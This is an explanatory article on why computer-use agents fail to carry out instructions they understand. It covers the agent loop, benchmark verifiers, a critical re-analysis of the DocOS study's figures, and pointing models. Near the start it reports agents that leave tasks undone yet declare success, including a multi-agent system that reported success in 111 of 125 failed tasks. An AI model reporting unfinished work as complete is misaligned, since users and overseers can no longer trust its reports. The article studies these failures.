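# The grounding gap in computer-use agents: why agents that understand an instruction still fail to carry it out on screen

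## How a computer-use agent turns an instruction into clicks and keystrokes

A computer-use agent, or GUI agent, is an AI system that operates ordinary software through its graphical interface. It takes a plain-language instruction and a screenshot and returns mouse and keyboard actions, such as a click at a particular point, a drag or a few keystrokes. The software needs no special connection, so an agent can in principle use any program that a person can.

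A characteristic failure of these agents is to open the right dialog for a change the user requested, change nothing in it, and report that the job is done. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of desktop agents for blind users, describes a similar failure. Asked to save a Word file as a PDF, an agent found the export option and selected PDF but never clicked the Save button that would have written the file. In tests of ParaGUI, a system that splits a task among several agents, *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) found that the system had reported success in 111 of 125 failed tasks.

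In the Word case, the agent plainly recognised the request, since it went to the right place, but it failed to carry it out. The grounding gap is this shortfall between recognising what an instruction asks and performing the actions that achieve it. *DocOS* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks taken from software manuals, describes it as a gap between "high-level instruction recognition and low-level action grounding". Following an attempt from the instruction to the last click helps show where it can fail.

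### The loop

A computer-use agent consists of a multimodal model, which is a language model that takes in images as well as text, and a harness, which is an ordinary program. The harness captures the screen, passes the picture to the model and carries out each action the model chooses. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, Claude has 17 commands, including screenshot, left_click, type and zoom, and the developer's own application executes all of them.

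In each turn, the harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's instruction and a record of earlier turns. The model outputs an action as short text, such as a click at the point (300, 540), and the harness moves the pointer there and presses the button. The application may or may not respond, and the harness takes the next screenshot. The loop ends when the model outputs a closing action or reaches a step limit. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, sets that limit at 15. *GoldiBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of image, vector and 3D editing, allows 100 steps.

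Small engineering choices in the loop affect what the agent has to work with. *MyPCBench* (2026), another desktop benchmark, uses a screen of 1280 by 800 pixels, and its Claude agent resizes each screenshot to 1280 by 720. A button 400 pixels down the real screen is then 360 pixels down in the resized screenshot. The harness must convert the model's coordinates back to desktop pixels before it clicks, or the click would land 40 pixels too high. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents' speed, describes this conversion for every harness that resizes. The MyPCBench agents also keep the full text of their past actions but only the 20 most recent screenshots, so at step 30 an agent still has a record that it clicked somewhere at step 5 but can no longer see what it clicked on.

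### The state and the screenshot

Researchers write the loop down as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. Call the state of the computer at step t sₜ, the observation (usually the screenshot) oₜ and the action aₜ. Let I be the instruction and hₜ the history, that is, the earlier observations and actions. The agent's policy π, in practice the model together with its prompt, picks the action:

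aₜ ~ π( · | I, hₜ, oₜ)

The computer then moves to a new state and draws a new screen:

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)  and  oₜ₊₁ = Ω(sₜ₊₁)

Here the transition function T is the software's behaviour, and Ω draws the state on the screen. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of how agents recover from their own mistakes, treats T as random, which suits software whose pages load at varying speeds.

The policy depends on the observation oₜ and never on the state sₜ. In the formulation of *HybridCUA* (2026), sₜ is the complete state of the computer, while the agent gets only the current screenshot and the text output of any command it has just run. Much of sₜ is therefore missing from what the agent gets, including the contents of the clipboard, the layer that a tool will act on when the layer panel is closed, and often the field that will receive the next keystroke. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) gives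 the example of the word "Send" on a screen. The screenshot usually doesn't show whether the word belongs to an enabled button, or which control will have the keyboard focus after a click. A program's application state is everything in it, visible or not, that determines what the next action will do.

Suppose two states, s and s′, look the same on screen, so that Ω(s) = Ω(s′), and the agent's history is the same in both. The policy then has identical inputs, so it chooses its action in the same way in both. The result can still differ, because T(s, a) and T(s′, a) need not be equal. For example, Ctrl+V might paste a paragraph in one state and a password in the other. A better model alone does not remove this problem. History can remove it if the agent did the copying and still has the record. So can an extra action that brings the difference onto the screen, such as opening a panel. But OSWorld's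 tasks often begin midway through somebody's work, with programs already open, so part of the relevant history took place before the agent's first screenshot.

The actions are few and low-level. Liu and colleagues list sixteen actions for DocOS, modelled on OSWorld's, and most desktop agents use a similar set.

| Action | What the agent supplies | What the application state supplies |
|---|---|---|
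| Click, double-click, right-click | A point, or nothing (the click then lands wherever the pointer is) | Which window lies on top there; whether the control is enabled |
| Drag | An end point | What the pointer has hold of at the start |
| Scroll | A distance | Which pane moves |
| Type | The text | The field that has the keyboard focus |
| Press a key, hotkey | The keys | The command bound to those keys at that moment |
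| Wait | Nothing | Whether the application has finished reacting |
| Done, fail | Nothing | Nothing; the run ends |

The action set has no single action for "set the brightness" or "export as PDF", so the agent has to perform such operations through clicks and keystrokes. The right-hand column shows how much of the result depends on the program. For example, a typing action specifies the text but not where it goes, so correct text ends up in the wrong place whenever the wrong element has keyboard focus.

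### One instruction, worked through in GIMP

Suppose a user has a photo open in GIMP, a free image editor, and tells an agent to "raise this image's brightness by 20". The agent can do this in six actions. It clicks Colors in the menu bar, clicks Brightness-Contrast, triple-clicks the number on the Brightness slider, types 20, clicks OK and outputs done. The median task in the OSWorld benchmark also takes six steps, according to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI.

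The agent's decisions do not correspond one to one with those actions. Before it clicks anything, the agent has to choose an operation, and several GIMP operations can lighten a picture. GIMP's manual page for *Brightness-Contrast* recommends other tools, such as Levels, for important images. The word "brightness" is not enough to identify the operation, because two of the eleven GIMP operations that Yang and colleagues use in GoldiBench have a field with that name, and one of them is an artistic glow filter.

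Then the agent must know where to find the operation. Brightness-Contrast is a hidden operation, meaning its control isn't visible until another action reveals it, in this case opening the Colors menu. (A user can also add its icon to the toolbox, which keeps it visible.) An agent that doesn't know which menu to open has to search, and each wrong menu uses up a step.

The open dialog has a Brightness slider, a Contrast slider, a row of presets, a button that transfers the settings to the Levels tool, and some preview options. Choosing the Brightness slider is easy for anyone who can read, but to click it, an agent must turn the words "Brightness slider" into a pair of coordinates precise enough to land on it.

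The agent can set the value incorrectly even though the user has stated it. Positive numbers brighten and negative ones darken, so the entry is 20, provided the user meant 20 units on the slider and not 20 percent. To drag the slider, the agent has to let go at exactly the right pixel, and to type the number, it has to have the right field in focus. GIMP also lets the agent drag on the image itself, where vertical movement changes brightness and horizontal movement changes contrast, so a slightly slanted drag changes both. Most requests for photo edits do not include a number, and Yang and colleagues test judging the amount as a separate skill from operating the software.

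Often, a change takes effect only when the agent clicks OK or presses Return. This commit step varies between programs, and many settings panels have none because they apply each change at once. A habit learned in one application can therefore be wrong in the next.

Finally, the agent has to check whether the edit worked. With the preview option on, the photo on the canvas looks brighter even before anyone clicks OK, so an agent that checks only the picture may stop there, leaving the dialog open and the edit unapplied. Better signs are that the dialog has closed and that the Edit menu now offers to undo Brightness-Contrast. But the agent can't tell from these signs whether the whole photo changed, because the tool works on the active layer or the current selection. If the user had earlier selected a patch of sky, only that patch gets brighter.

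### Two meanings of "grounding"

Research papers use "grounding" for two different parts of this example. One is finding a control's coordinates from a description, as when the agent turns "the Brightness slider" into a point on the screen. Pointing is a clearer name for this. The other, action grounding, is turning an instruction, or one step of a plan, into the interface actions that produce its effect. In this example, that includes every action from opening the Colors menu to clicking the OK button.

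A single paper can use more than one meaning of grounding. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines grounding as mapping an instruction and a screenshot to a specific executable action, including the kind of action. This is close to action grounding for a single step, but the paper's benchmark measures pointing, since it scores an answer by whether its coordinates fall inside a box that annotators drew around the correct spot. DocOS (Liu and colleagues) uses the broad meaning throughout. It counts an agent that opens the relevant panel but doesn't change the parameter as an action grounding failure, even if every click was accurate.

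An agent with flawless pointing could hit Colors, the menu entry, the slider and the OK button whenever it was told to aim at them, and still fail the brightness task because it never decided to click OK. An agent can also commit the edit by pressing Return, which requires no pointing. Benchmark scores showing that models have nearly mastered grounding in the narrow sense are therefore weak evidence that they can carry out an instruction.

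### How a program decides whether the task was done

In *cua-speedrun*, a benchmark task consists of an environment, an initial state, an instruction and a verification function. The verification function, or verifier, is a program that inspects the final application state to determine whether the agent did the task. DocOS writes it as a function V(s, G) that returns 1 if the state s meets the goal conditions G and 0 otherwise. The agent's closing statement normally doesn't affect the result. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) describes runs in which the agent completes a plausible sequence of steps and declares success, but fails because the files it leaves behind are wrong.

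An OSWorld verifier uses a getter function to extract the relevant item from the final state, such as the edited file or the text in a window, and an evaluator function to check it. For the brightness task, a getter could fetch the image and an evaluator could compare its pixels with the original's. OSWorld can save files or reopen applications after the agent stops, so an unsaved edit may pass in one task and fail in another. Yang and colleagues read the released code and found that OSWorld's checks for an increase or a decrease test only the direction of the change, so an agent that set the brightness to 5 or to 90 would pass such a check.

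The verdict also covers the whole run. *OS-MAP* (2025), for example, gives a single 0 or 1 at the end and no credit for steps along the way. Consider four agents that fail the brightness task. One never finds the menu. Another opens the dialog and cancels it. A third types 20 while the focus is outside the dialog's fields, then clicks OK with the slider unchanged. The fourth sets the slider correctly but mistakes the preview for the finished edit and stops without clicking OK. These are failures of location, commitment, focus and checking, respectively, but all four leave the image unchanged. Any verifier that examines only the image must therefore return 0 for each and cannot tell them apart.

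Locating the error takes other evidence, such as the trajectory, the recorded sequence of screenshots and actions. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* examines all 125 failed runs individually and assigns each a primary root cause. This method relies heavily on the judgement of the person reading the trajectory when several decisions went wrong in the same run. Researchers can instead give the agent an oracle, meaning a correct piece of the solution such as the right manual page or click target, and measure how many tasks it still fails.

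## The DocOS study of agents that were given the manual

In May 2026 Liu and colleagues reported an oracle experiment on DocOS, their benchmark of tasks from software manuals. Agents attempted the tasks with no documentation, with whatever documentation they could find, and with the correct instructions given to them. The best of the six models completed 16.70% of the tasks with no documentation and 17.98% with the correct instructions.

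Taken at face value, this means that most agent failures aren't caused by not knowing the procedure, because giving agents the procedure changes almost nothing. The paper appeared at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and describes the grounding gap more directly than any earlier study. But its averages don't match its stated number of tasks, and its printed examples of the two main errors don't show those errors.

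### The tasks and the two phases

DocOS has 817 tasks in 20 applications. Each task has an instruction, the address of the documentation page that explains the operation, and a list of steps drawn from that page. One task asks the agent to turn a block of code into a separate method in PyCharm, a code editor. The agent has to select the code, open the Extract Method dialog from a menu, name the method, set its parameters, check a preview and click OK. Easy tasks average 3.13 steps, medium tasks 5.81 and hard tasks 11.56.

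The tasks are spread unevenly across applications. PyCharm accounts for 257 and IntelliJ IDEA for 163, and both are JetBrains products with very similar menus. Blender, a 3D modelling program, adds 125, and Postman, a tool for testing web services, adds 94. VLC and Geany have one each. The overall scores therefore mostly describe how agents handle programming tools.

Human reviewers checked 160 of the tasks and found that 148 had consistent, unambiguous and executable instructions. If the rest of the benchmark is similar, about one task in 13 has flawed instructions.

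In each attempt, the agent first gets 15 steps to find the official documentation by typing its own search terms into Microsoft Edge. It then gets 50 steps to carry out the task in the application, using what it found. To test what the documentation adds, Liu and colleagues also ran the agents without the search phase, and with an oracle document containing the correct instructions.

DocOS tested six open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. An appendix adds Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger relative of one of the six, and a system built from Qwen3-VL-8B with AutoGen, a framework for combining agents.

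### Scores with and without the right page

The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed in the three settings. The second column shows how often the model's own search ended on the expected page.

| Model | Found the expected page | Completed, no document | Completed, own search | Completed, oracle document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 2.48% | 16.70% | 17.31% | 17.98% |
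| MAI-UI-8B | 2.89% | 10.18% | 10.96% | 12.04% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 1.54% | 5.27% | 5.58% | 5.81% |
| GELab-Zero-4B-preview | 3.23% | 4.25% | 4.36% | 4.83% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.23% | 4.01% | 4.23% | 4.44% |
| Aguvis-7B | 0.00% | 1.91% | 1.95% | 2.10% |

Searching raised completion by 0.04 to 0.78 points. This is a weak test of the manual because five of the six models almost never reached the expected page. Qwen3-VL-8B reached it in 42% of tasks but still gained only 0.22 points. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B reached it in 45.66% of tasks and completed 6.21%. The AutoGen system completed 5.13%.

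The search scores are probably too low. A search counts as successful only if the agent's final address contains the expected address. The paper gives a Blender task about snapping in the video preview as an example of imprecise searching. The agent ended on the Blender manual's page about preview snapping, but the expected address belongs to a page about a sun-beams filter. The agent would have failed even if the expected address had been for the right page, because it had opened the development edition of the manual, whose address differs from that of the standard edition.

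A second measure in the appendix supports the same conclusion. It uses Sentence-BERT, a language model that compares texts by meaning, to score how similar the retrieved page is to the expected one. MAI-UI-8B scores 32.19 and Qwen3-VL-8B scores 37.88 on this measure, a much smaller gap than under the address rule, where they score 2.89 and 42.23.

With the oracle document, the models don't have to search, but their scores were only 0.15 to 1.08 percentage points higher than with their own searches. Liu and colleagues report these gains as percentages of each model's earlier score, which makes them look larger. GELab-Zero's gain of 10.78%, for instance, is a rise from 4.36% of tasks to 4.83%. UI-TARS had the smallest relative gain of the six models, but it gained more points than GELab-Zero, 0.67 against 0.47.

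### The two execution errors

To find out why agents failed, the authors read a random sample of failed runs. They name two main causes in the execution phase:

- **Action grounding failure:** the agent has trouble turning instructions into concrete actions whose effect somebody could verify, as when it opens the right panel and changes nothing.
- **Context misidentification:** the agent does not recognise the context that an operation needs. It may, for example, skip entering a required mode such as Edit Mode, so that the later operations never take effect.

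The paper does not report the sample size or the number of failures of each kind, so it cannot show which of the two errors is more common or how many of the failures they account for together. *GUI vs. CLI*, by comparison, sorts 80 failed runs by type and reports the share of each.

The appendix gives one worked example of each error. In the example of action grounding failure, the agent had to create a folder for test code in PyCharm, mark it as a "Test Sources Root" through the right-click menu, and make sure that it now had the matching icon. The agent created and marked the folder correctly, but it failed because nothing in the recorded run confirmed that the icon had appeared. This is a checking problem at most, because the agent had changed the right setting.

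The example of context misidentification has the same PyCharm instruction printed at the top, but the steps below it come from Zotero, a program for managing references. In those steps, the agent should create a book-section entry, add a creator line, and change that new line from author to editor. The agent filled in the titles but then changed the existing author line to editor instead of adding a line. Arguably it edited the wrong line, which would be a context error in a loose sense. But the agent did not fail to enter any mode in this example.

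Neither example makes the authors' descriptions wrong, but readers have to take the two categories on the authors' word.

### A judge that counts steps

Liu and colleagues define task completion by the final state of the application, but the prompt in their appendix has a language model judge count how many of the correct steps the agent completed. The judge is given the task, the list of correct steps and a text record of what the agent did. The explanations under the two examples above follow the format set by this prompt, so the judge's step counts seem to have decided at least some of the verdicts.

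Counting completed steps can overstate or understate an agent's progress. The prompt tells the judge to include steps that the agent was "very close to completing successfully". Some of the listed steps are also not things an agent should do. One task for Anki, a flashcard program, is to fix display problems by switching to software rendering. The first step makes the switch in the preferences, the second makes the same switch from a terminal as an alternative, and the third explains how to restore the default. An agent that does only the first step has finished the task but gets credit for one step out of three, and doing the third step would undo the fix.

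Judging steps is also harder than judging outcomes. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), automatic verifiers agreed with human labels less often on the process than on the outcome in all three settings tested.

The scoring probably favours agents given the oracle document, which lists the steps the judge will count. An agent with no document may reach the goal by its own route, such as a keyboard shortcut, and lose credit because the route differs from that list. The oracle document still added almost nothing, so this likely bias strengthens the main result.

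### How many tasks lie behind the averages

The printed averages do not come from 817 tasks. With its own search, UI-TARS completed 30.86% of the easy tasks, 17.32% of the medium ones and 13.08% of the hard ones. Weighted by the number of DocOS tasks at each level (265 easy, 298 medium and 254 hard), these scores average 20.4%, but the paper reports 17.31%. No whole number of successes out of 817 gives that figure either, since 141 would be 17.26% and 142 would be 17.38%.

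UI-TARS's completion scores exactly fit a smaller set of 520 tasks, with 81 easy, 179 medium and 260 hard. On that set, it would have completed 25 easy, 31 medium and 34 hard tasks. The same task counts reproduce every completion score that the paper gives for three other models in this setting.

| Model | Easy, of 81 | Medium, of 179 | Hard, of 260 | All, of 520 | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
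| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25 | 31 | 34 | 90 | 17.31% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 17 | 14 | 26 | 57 | 10.96% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 8 | 11 | 10 | 29 | 5.58% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 6 | 10 | 22 | 4.23% |

The figure of 520 tasks is inferred from the percentages. It implies six more hard tasks than the benchmark contains, so the authors would also have assigned difficulty levels differently when they scored the agents. The scores of GELab-Zero and Aguvis don't fit either 520 or 817 tasks.

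This matters because the gains are so small. With 520 tasks, each task is worth 0.19 points, so UI-TARS gained about three tasks from searching and another three or four from the oracle. Aguvis gained 0.04 points from searching, which is less than one task even out of 817.

In the other two settings, without a document and with the oracle, none of the eight scores for the four models in the table corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 520 or 817. The scores may be averages over several runs, or the agents may have attempted somewhat different tasks in each setting. If the tasks differed, a gain could come from easier tasks rather than the document.

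Chance alone could also produce differences of this size. If the tasks are independent, a success rate p measured on n tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For UI-TARS that is √(0.1731 × 0.8269 / 520), or about 1.7 points, which is larger than its 1.28-point rise from no document to the oracle. Comparing settings on the same tasks would remove some of this noise, but agents also vary from run to run on identical tasks. In *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026), UI-TARS-1.5-7B averaged 36.83% over five runs on OSWorld tasks from five applications, with a standard deviation of 3.09 points.

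All six models improved at both stages. If chance alone decided the direction, six improvements out of six would happen once in 64 times, so there is some evidence of a small real effect, unless the task sets differed. The more useful finding is that correct instructions did not help these models much. Noise of two or three points can hide or create a one-point gain, but it could hardly hide a gain of ten.

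The paper's claims about task length are also hard to reconcile with its results. Liu and colleagues report that success with documents falls to nearly zero for almost all models once a task needs more than four steps. Hard tasks average 11.56 steps, yet UI-TARS completed 13.08% of them and MAI-UI 10.00%. Either these two models are exceptions or their successes came from unusually short hard tasks.

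DocOS also reports that most models succeed nearly always on one-step tasks with a document and often almost never without one. If UI-TARS followed that pattern, documents would turn every one-step task from a failure into a success. Its overall gain was only 0.61 points, so one-step tasks could make up at most about 0.6% of the set, or three of the 520 tasks, assuming documents did no harm elsewhere. The steepest part of the curve would then be based on only a few tasks.

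### Why the right instructions helped so little

Liu and colleagues think that MAI-UI and GELab-Zero, which had the largest relative gains in the oracle condition, are held back mainly by finding information and can follow instructions well once they have them. They suspect that UI-TARS and Qwen3-VL-8B, which gained less in relative terms, are distracted by long documents or can't pick out the relevant actions. This division is shaky, since it disappears for UI-TARS when gains are measured in percentage points. MAI-UI also failed 88% of tasks even with the correct instructions, so it is odd to say that it follows instructions well.

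A simpler reading that fits all six models is that they cannot reliably carry out a procedure even when they have it, so execution limits their performance and better information barely helps. The term "grounding gap" suggests this reading. A result for a much stronger model also supports it. In *GUI vs. CLI*, GPT-5.4 passed 59.7% of 176 tasks with ordinary instructions and 60.2% with step-by-step procedures.

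A brief plan with the same content as the manual should help a lot if length and clutter are the problem, but only a little if execution is. Yoon and colleagues ran something close to this test on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best model in DocOS. A separate 27-billion-parameter model read the relevant manual sections and the first screenshot, then wrote a plan for UI-TARS to follow. Success on OSWorld's LibreOffice Calc spreadsheet tasks rose from 14.47% to 25.53%.

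So UI-TARS could execute more than it managed alone, which counts against the view that its failures are purely failures of execution. The evidence is thin, though. The 25.53% comes from a single run, and the five baseline runs had a standard deviation of 6.45 points. The larger model may also have contributed knowledge of its own. In the one task that Yoon and colleagues describe in detail, UI-TARS alone repeated the same three clicks 16 times and ran out of steps. It finished in seven steps with a plan that the larger model wrote without the manual, and in five with a plan based on the manual.

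DocOS includes no frontier model, and frontier models score much higher on OSWorld. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.66% of the same OSWorld tasks on which UI-TARS averaged 36.83%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces results the OSWorld team has verified, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026. A model that can already operate the interface might get much more out of a manual than a model that can't.

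*TutorialGUI* (Fu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.5, a strong model, on 169 tasks in six scientific applications. Averaged over the applications, the model completed 19.92% of the tasks without help and 24.55% when given passages retrieved from the official tutorials in their original form. The passages helped a great deal in KAlgebra, a mathematics program, but lowered the score from 12.75% to 8.82% in GRASS GIS, a mapping program, and from 25.00% to 20.83% in TeXstudio, a document editor.

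Fu and colleagues then had an agent try out the tutorials' procedures in the real applications. It filled in missing steps, kept only the procedures that had the intended effect, and explored related operations that the tutorials never covered. GPT-5.5 completed 48.19% of the tasks with the resulting library. Most of the gain came from the exploration, since GPT-5.5 completed only 29.92% with the tested tutorial procedures alone.

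Another comparison from the same study is more relevant to the DocOS oracle. Short notes explaining each application's concepts and behaviour, without procedures, brought GPT-5.5 to 32.39%. Adding untested procedures from the tutorials lowered the score to 25.85%. The oracle document that Liu and colleagues gave their agents was close to a list of steps from a manual page. Such a list can be correct for a human reader and still leave out the starting state it assumes, or a click that its writer thought too obvious to mention. Some of what seem to be execution failures in DocOS may therefore come from a lack of knowledge that the manual doesn't contain.

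## Pointing at the right control

An agent following a manual's instruction to click the Slide Transition icon must still find the icon on the screen. When LibreOffice Impress, a presentation editor, runs full-screen at 1920 by 1080 pixels, the icon is in the narrow strip of buttons down the right-hand edge, with its centre at (1888, 438).

### How a model writes a coordinate

Most recent pointing models take in the screenshot and a description of the target, then write those two numbers as text, the same way they produce words. The scale differs between models and tests. EvalScope's *ScreenSpot-Pro*, a packaged version of a pointing benchmark, uses fractions between 0 and 1, so the icon is at about (0.983, 0.406). The harness converts this back to pixels.

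The usual training method gives a model many screenshots, each with a description and the position of the target's centre, and trains it to reproduce that position. In the example, the only right answer is (1888, 438). A click at (1893, 441) would also hit the icon, but training penalises it. Savarese, Xiong and Li (2025), in *GTA1*, argue that this mismatch between training and task is why such models do poorly on large, crowded screens. Ordinary text training also ignores distance. It scores a model by the probability it gave to the correct characters, so a wrong digit that moves the click by one pixel can be penalised as heavily as one that moves it by a thousand.

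GTA1 uses reinforcement learning instead, in which a model makes attempts and learns from a reward. For each screenshot and description, the model guesses N points. Guess n, at (xₙ, yₙ), earns the reward

rₙ = 1 if x_min ≤ xₙ ≤ x_max and y_min ≤ yₙ ≤ y_max, and 0 otherwise,

where the four limits are the edges of a box around the target. A point near the corner of the icon is worth as much as its exact centre. The method then compares each reward with the average of the N rewards, r̄, and divides by their standard deviation, σ:

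Aₙ = (rₙ − r̄) / σ

If two of eight guesses land on the icon, the average reward is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. Each hit gets a weight of +1.73 and each miss a weight of −0.58, and the update makes the hits more likely and the misses less likely. A clipping rule discourages large shifts in any single update. When all eight guesses miss, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that screenshot. The method therefore needs a starting model that hits the target at least occasionally. Savarese and colleagues started with existing models from the UI-TARS and OpenCUA families.

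The reward is reliable only if the boxes are accurate. Tools that read element positions from the interface can report positions that don't match the screenshot, for example while a menu is still opening, so the team discarded examples whose box barely overlapped anything a separate detector found on the screen. They also dropped the step of having the model write out its reasoning before answering, which other pointing projects had borrowed from reinforcement learning work in other areas. Reasoning lowered accuracy on single screenshots but helped in live use, when the model also had the task and its earlier steps in view.

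### What passes between a planner and a pointing model

In GTA1, a planner decides what to click and a pointing model finds the target on the screen. The planner is a general-purpose model that gets the user's instruction, the screenshot and the history. At each step it proposes several actions, a judge model picks one, and the pointing model turns it into a point, unless the action is a keystroke or typed text. Savarese and colleagues added the judge because many actions in real software are irreversible, so an agent can't try out a sequence of clicks and then undo it.

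*Agent S2* (Agashe, Wong and colleagues, 2025) divides the work further. A manager model breaks the task into subgoals, and a worker model chooses the next action and describes its target in writing, such as "the Slide Transition icon in the right-hand sidebar". The pointing model receives only that description and the current screenshot, and returns x and y coordinates.

Splitting planning from pointing lets the best available reasoning model do the planning even if it points badly, but the pointing model's only information about the task is the worker's description. If that description is "the close button" and the screen has three, the pointing model can't determine which one the task needs. The worker can write a better description after the wrong window closes, but by then the agent has used at least one extra step and lost whatever was in the window.

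Agent S2 also has two specialists for targets that a single description handles poorly. To select a passage of text, the worker supplies its first and last words, and a text-recognition program finds where the passage begins and ends. For spreadsheets, the worker lists cells with their new values, and a program writes the values in directly, without any pointing.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as manager and worker, Agent S2 completed 27.0% of OSWorld tasks within 15 steps and 34.5% within 50. Anthropic's agent, running the same model, completed 15.5% and 26.0%. Better pointing probably accounts for some of the difference, but Agent S2 also replans after every subgoal and uses stored past experience, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pointing.

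### Small targets and icons without words

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is the standard test of pointing in professional software. Each of its 1,581 items has a screenshot, an instruction such as "delete file or folder", and a box around the one correct target. An answer is correct if the point falls inside the box. The items come from 23 applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB, across three operating systems. People with at least five years' experience of each application recorded the items during their normal work, using a shortcut key that froze the screen while they drew the box and wrote the instruction.

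The targets in ScreenSpot-Pro cover 0.07% of the screenshot on average, or a square about 38 pixels wide on a 1920 by 1080 screen. In ScreenSpot, the easier test that came before it, the average target covers 2.01%, or a square about 204 pixels wide.

The size of a control matters because many models shrink a screenshot before they process it. QwenVL-7B, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested, works on images of 448 by 448 pixels and got 0.1% of the items right. When a screenshot 2560 pixels wide is shrunk to that size, a 24-pixel icon becomes about four pixels wide, too small to show what it depicts. An error of two pixels in the shrunken image becomes 11 pixels on the real screen, almost enough for a click aimed at the icon's centre to miss it.

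Zooming in should help with small controls, so Li and colleagues tried it on OS-Atlas-7B, the strongest model at the time. In one version, the model made a first guess, then pointed again on a crop of the screen around that guess. In another, GPT-4o suggested which parts of the window to search, and OS-Atlas-7B pointed within them.

| Method | Targets with text | Icons without text | All |
|---|---|---|---|
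| OS-Atlas-7B on the whole screenshot | 28.1% | 4.0% | 18.9% |
| Second guess on a crop | 55.7% | 15.1% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o directs the search | 64.1% | 22.4% | 48.1% |

Zooming doubled the score on targets with text, so small size and clutter caused much of the difficulty there. Crops of 512 by 512 pixels were too tight, and accuracy fell to 25.1% because the model lost the surroundings that help identify a control.

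Accuracy on icons improved too, but even the best method missed more than three quarters of them. Poor vision can't be the main cause. Li and colleagues point out that professional programs have too many functions to label in words, that their designers assume users already know the buttons, and that the symbols have specialist meanings that rarely appear in the web pages models learn from. A model can therefore detect an icon without recognizing that it matches the instruction. GPT-4o pointed correctly on only 0.8% of the items by itself, but its knowledge of where controls usually are made it a useful guide for another model.

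Xie and colleagues object that ScreenSpot-Pro makes pointing artificially hard by using resolutions that people rarely work at. Li and colleagues, who built the benchmark, favoured screens larger than 1920 by 1080, turned off the display scaling that would have enlarged the buttons, and captured both monitors when the expert had two. A low score therefore overstates the trouble an agent would have on an ordinary laptop, though the icons would be just as obscure there.

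### Pointing as software knowledge

Xie and colleagues think that pointing itself requires knowledge of software, an understanding of screen layout, and fine control. Their benchmark, OSWorld-G, has 564 items based on screenshots from earlier agents' attempts at OSWorld tasks, at the ordinary resolutions of 720p and 1080p. Some items only require matching words in the instruction to words on the screen. Others require finding an icon from its function, one of several similar buttons in different parts of the window, or the gap between two particular characters in a line of text.

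Every item also has a second version of its instruction that someone who doesn't know the software could follow. For example, "click Save" could become "click the picture of a floppy disk." A model that fails the first version but passes the second can click accurately enough, but it didn't know which control the first version meant.

For 54 items, the correct response is to refuse because the target isn't on the screen. One asks the model to open Firefox when nothing on the screen belongs to Firefox. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model in the comparison that refused with any regularity, while the others nearly always returned a point. This is a hazard in a two-part agent, because when the planner calls for a button that doesn't exist, the result is a click somewhere on the screen instead of an error message.

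To supply the missing knowledge, Xie and colleagues built Jedi, a training set of 4 million examples. They collected icons from code repositories and websites and extracted others from the program files of Windows, macOS and Ubuntu software. They had language models write code for variations on standard interface parts, such as sliders, and rendered it to get the exact position of each part. For whole-screen layouts, they used design templates and real screenshots. In some examples the model finds the target from a description, and in others it describes what is inside a marked box.

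Training on Jedi raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score of the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL from 25.9% to 36.1%, and that of the 7-billion version from 27.6% to 39.5%. Jedi also included more than 2.6 million examples in which the instruction didn't match the screenshot, but the trained models still rarely refused such instructions.

The gain carried over to whole tasks. A general model that had completed 5% of OSWorld tasks completed 27% when a Jedi model did the pointing, so inaccurate clicks had clearly been holding it back. But 73% of the tasks still failed, and this result gives no reason to expect that better pointing alone would fix the rest.

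### From the main failure to a smaller one

Misclicks used to be the obvious explanation for failure. In OSWorld's 2024 analysis of failed runs, inaccurate clicks were the most common error. In 2025, Agashe and colleagues listed imprecise pointing first among the limitations of agents, and Xie and colleagues called it a "critical bottleneck." But Agashe and colleagues already found more planning failures than pointing failures in the failed runs of Agent S2, which has a specialist for pointing. Part of that shift is arithmetic, since removing one kind of error raises the share of every other kind.

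Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro have since risen substantially. Savarese and colleagues collected the 2025 figures below, and the 2026 figures come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model.

| Model | Score on ScreenSpot-Pro | Year of report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.7% | 2025 |
| OpenAI's Operator | 36.6% | 2025 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 (proprietary version) | 61.6% | 2025 |
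| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% | 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | 2026 |

GPT-6 Astra missed about 115 of the 1,581 targets, and GPT-5.6 Sol missed about 365. The score for Claude Fable 5 comes from Mythos, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

Comparisons between companies should be made with care. *Why your AI Agent keeps misclicking*, a guide by the developers of the MAI-UI models, reports that pointing scores are rarely published with the coordinate system, the image resolution, the prompt, or whether the model could zoom in. Zooming in can raise a score by more than a new generation of models does, as it did for OS-Atlas-7B. The 2026 scores in the table are all for models without tools, so zooming doesn't affect the comparison, but resolution and prompt may still vary. The 16-point gap between OpenAI's two models is therefore better evidence of progress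 than the five-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.

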